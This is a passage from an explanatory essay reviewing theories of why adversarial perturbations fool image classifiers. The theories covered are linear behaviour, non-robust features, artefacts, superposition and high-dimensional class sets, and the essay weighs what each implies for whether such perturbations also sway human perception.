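The same arithmetic can apply to people, since brain cells also combine many inputs. How much a network's perturbation affects a person depends on how similar their weights are. In the example, if the person's weights were unrelated to the network's, the perturbation would act as noise, with a typical shift of 0.03. If 55% of the person's weights had the same sign as the network's, the shift would be 0.1, a tenth of the effect on the network. The linear account is therefore compatible with almost any amount of human susceptibility. It also gives no reason to expect people to understand the weights of an accurate classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the most effective perturbation against a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The perturbation raised the error rate to 99%, but had no recognisable connection with the difference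 between a 3 and a 7.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the weights follow real patterns in the photographs. They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

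E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if this remains true after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this stricter condition. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To show that non-robust features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that looked mislabelled:

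1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until a standard network labels it "cat".
3. File it under "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on such pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
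|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the same wrong label for every picture in a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score about 10%. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify ordinary photographs.

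Ilyas and colleagues discuss two objections. Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations also carry a small amount of robust information, which could explain some of the accuracy with random labels. This is less likely to explain the last row, where the robust features indicate the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify from them. Non-robust features therefore cannot explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

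*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more serious objection. The study tested the same features with three training methods that do not use labels. Robust features remained nearly as useful as ordinary photographs, but non-robust features became almost useless. Attacks computed under one training method also rarely worked on networks trained by another. A pattern can therefore be present in the photographs but help only networks trained in a particular way.

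This matters for people, who learn to see mostly without labels. Because non-robust features exist, a perturbation made to fool a network could also sway people, if their eyes can resolve the pattern and their brains use it. Goh's result suggests that the small bias measured in people might instead come from traces of robust features that the attack altered along with the non-robust ones.

### Useful by-products

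A pattern in an image can predict the label without being a property of the object shown. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate over adversarial examples had overlooked artefacts, which are neither random noise nor features of the object. A lens flare, for example, shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends partly on the lens.

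Buckner's closest analogy to a neural network comes from signal processing. An engineer can approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, but the sum always overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misrepresents the signal's value there. Non-robust features might similarly arise when a network adds artifacts while processing real patterns.

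A feature that people fail to recognise is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Buckner therefore proposes looking for the same feature with many different machine learning methods, since a feature that appears under all of them is less likely to be a by-product of one. He also suggests testing whether scientists can control the thing they are studying by changing the feature.

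The evidence on the first of these tests is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures, and all five learned from the perturbations to some extent. The designs that learned most were also the ones the original network's attacks fooled most often. But the 2023 study found that the features lose most of their usefulness when the training method changes. They seem to be by-products of learning from labels more than of any one design. If so, they should have little influence on people, unless human vision produces similar by-products.

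### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) traces adversarial examples to how networks store features. The paper describes small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. The networks kept only the most important features when features appeared often, giving each its own dimension, but stored extra ones when features were rare, along directions that were not perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it makes features interfere with one another.

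Suppose that an embedding has two numbers but the network needs to record a snout, a wheel and a leaf. It can space the three directions 120 degrees apart:

snout = (1, 0), wheel = (−½, √3/2), leaf = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores a picture by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adding the results to form an embedding. It reads a feature back by multiplying the embedding by that feature's direction, number by number, adding the products and setting any negative total to zero.

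A picture with a snout of strength 1 and nothing else has the embedding (1, 0). The readings are 1 for the snout and −½ each for the wheel and the leaf. The network sets the two negative readings to zero, so it recovers all three features perfectly from two numbers.

Now an attacker adds a faint wheel and a faint leaf, each of strength 0.4. Their vertical parts cancel, and the embedding becomes (0.6, 0). The snout reading falls from 1 to 0.6, although the attacker did not change the snout. The wheel and leaf readings are both −0.3 and are set to zero, so the network detects neither of the features that caused the drop. If each feature had its own dimension, the snout reading would still be 1 and the other two would be 0.4.

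Such collisions seldom happen by chance when there are only a few rare features, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. As superposition formed in these small networks, their vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend the explanation to real networks, partly because other good theories did not require superposition.

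### Whether attacks follow the interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples in both directions. They trained 30 small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features were paired in opposite directions. They then trained networks adversarially, which reduced superposition. These networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

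For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, programs that try to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack with many steps raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack may therefore not need to activate many extra features, though one-step attacks also succeed less often.

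Non-robust features could explain the ResNet18 result too, if adversarial training reduces superposition by removing them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four conditions, including two in which standard networks kept all the features. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained networks had less superposition.

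The design made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so errors on them could add up to 900 times as much to the loss, and the network could drop the weak ones with little increase in loss. Superposition also does not always fall. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that networks use more features to become robust when the task is simple and they have ample capacity.

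Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined the attacks themselves. Their small networks received evidence for several classes, squeezed it into fewer dimensions, and had to name the class with the most evidence. The best perturbation δ for turning class j into class k is:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. Attacks found by following the gradient matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But the network is linear, so its gradient must point in nearly this direction whether or not the classes overlap. Better evidence comes from a network with one dimension per class, which has no superposition. In that network, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any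 input that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

The most useful result for the comparison with people concerns transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated:

| Inputs in the training data | Arrangement of the classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Different in each network | 5% |
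| Correlated in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Correlated across all classes | Nearly the same | 98% |

When the data strongly constrain which features can overlap, interference between those features gives separately trained networks the same weaknesses.

The researchers looked for similar patterns in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one example, an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlap between class directions predicted. When the ten classes shared two dimensions, predicted and actual side effects on the other classes correlated at 0.89. A strong correlation is hard to avoid in that case, though, because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16, and attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and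 colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause.

### Sets of images with too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues leave the network's features aside and ask how many different images it would accept as a cat. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the images to which it gives that label with over 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then estimate the number of dimensions from the variance λᵢ of the samples along each independent direction:

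d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, d is 100. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, d is close to 1.

CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 colour values. The set of pictures that a standard network assigned to each class had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class, or about 20 by a second method. For larger ImageNet pictures, the network's sets had over 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, while the photographs again had about 20. CLIP's set for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

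A set that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given picture, including one of something else, so an attacker needs only a small change to move a picture of a dog into the set for "cat". Salvatore and colleagues tested this idea on 18 networks of varying robustness. As they predicted, more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and sets with fewer dimensions lay farther from a random image. But even in the most robust networks, the sets averaged about 250 dimensions, and samples from them were recognisable only for a few classes with the fewest dimensions, such as deer (80) and dog (133).

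These tests are less independent than they appear. Every sample begins as random noise, which varies in all directions. If the set lies close to the starting points, the samples barely move to reach it, so they still vary in nearly all directions. A short distance therefore produces a high measured dimension partly because of the sampling method. The correlation with robustness does not depend on this link, but it does not show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust.

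The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets every image that a network accepts as a cat against a collection of photographs. People would also accept drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with any faint noise added. A fair comparison would sample the images that people confidently call cats, but nobody can do that by following a gradient. Those images would almost certainly still exclude the noise that standard networks accept, so the difference is real, though its size is uncertain.

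### What the accounts imply for people

The explanations overlap, and some results fit several of them. For instance, Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the relabelled pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used because attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about transfer.

| Account | Why attacks transfer between networks | Expected effect on people |
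|---|---|---|
| Linear behaviour | Networks learn similar weights | Depends on how similar people's weights are |
| Non-robust features | The photographs contain the same faint patterns | Some, if people see and use those patterns |
| Artefacts | Networks process and learn from images in similar ways | None, unless human vision has the same by-products |
| Interference | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | None from one network's accidental overlaps; perhaps some from overlaps that the data impose |
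| Too many dimensions | Not explained directly, since two large sets need not contain the same altered picture | Little for standard networks, more for networks with fewer dimensions |

Attacks made for one network also fool others, which rules out the idea that they mainly exploit accidents in one network's weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a single network from a group of twelve, the group's combined answer was still wrong for 87.9% of the digits. Elsayed and colleagues also found that their perturbations fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Either the photographs contain patterns that many networks use, or they lead many networks to the same overlaps.

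The evidence from people is harder to interpret. In the side-by-side comparisons, small perturbations swayed people only slightly but swayed an independent network strongly. People should not have been swayed at all if attacks used only accidental interference, and the two effects should have been much closer in size if attacks mainly used patterns people also rely on. Most of what transfers between networks must therefore be something that people lack or barely use. The slight bias in people could come from faint predictive patterns, leaked robust features, or overlaps that brains and networks both develop because cats and dogs look alike.

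Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people far more strongly than those from normally trained networks. Several accounts predict this, because adversarial training removes non-robust features, tends to reduce interference and lowers the dimension of a class. The peculiar invariances that metamers reveal suggest that individual networks also have their own quirks, but these would matter less for attacks computed on many networks at once.

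An experiment could separate the accounts by changing interference while keeping the photographs the same. Researchers would train several copies of one classifier on the same pictures, with either a wide or a narrow layer before the final step. They would compute equally large perturbations on each version and repeat Veerabadran and colleagues' side-by-side test with two opposing questions. The accounts predict different results:

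- **Non-robust features:** people's bias should stay about the same, because the photographs contain the same predictive patterns.
- **Interference:** the narrow networks should be easier to fool, but their perturbations should sway people less, because more of the budget goes to features that are unrelated to the target for anyone but the network.
- **Too many dimensions:** the bias should follow the measured dimension of each network's classes, whatever the width of the layer.

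The networks would need similar accuracy. The vision transformers in Stevinson and colleagues' study would be unsuitable because their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.3% to 58.7% as the layer narrowed. The researchers report that ResNet-50 was more stable. The experiment would also need many participants. Detecting a fall in matching choices from 56% to 53% would take about 4,300 choices for each width, even if every choice were independent.
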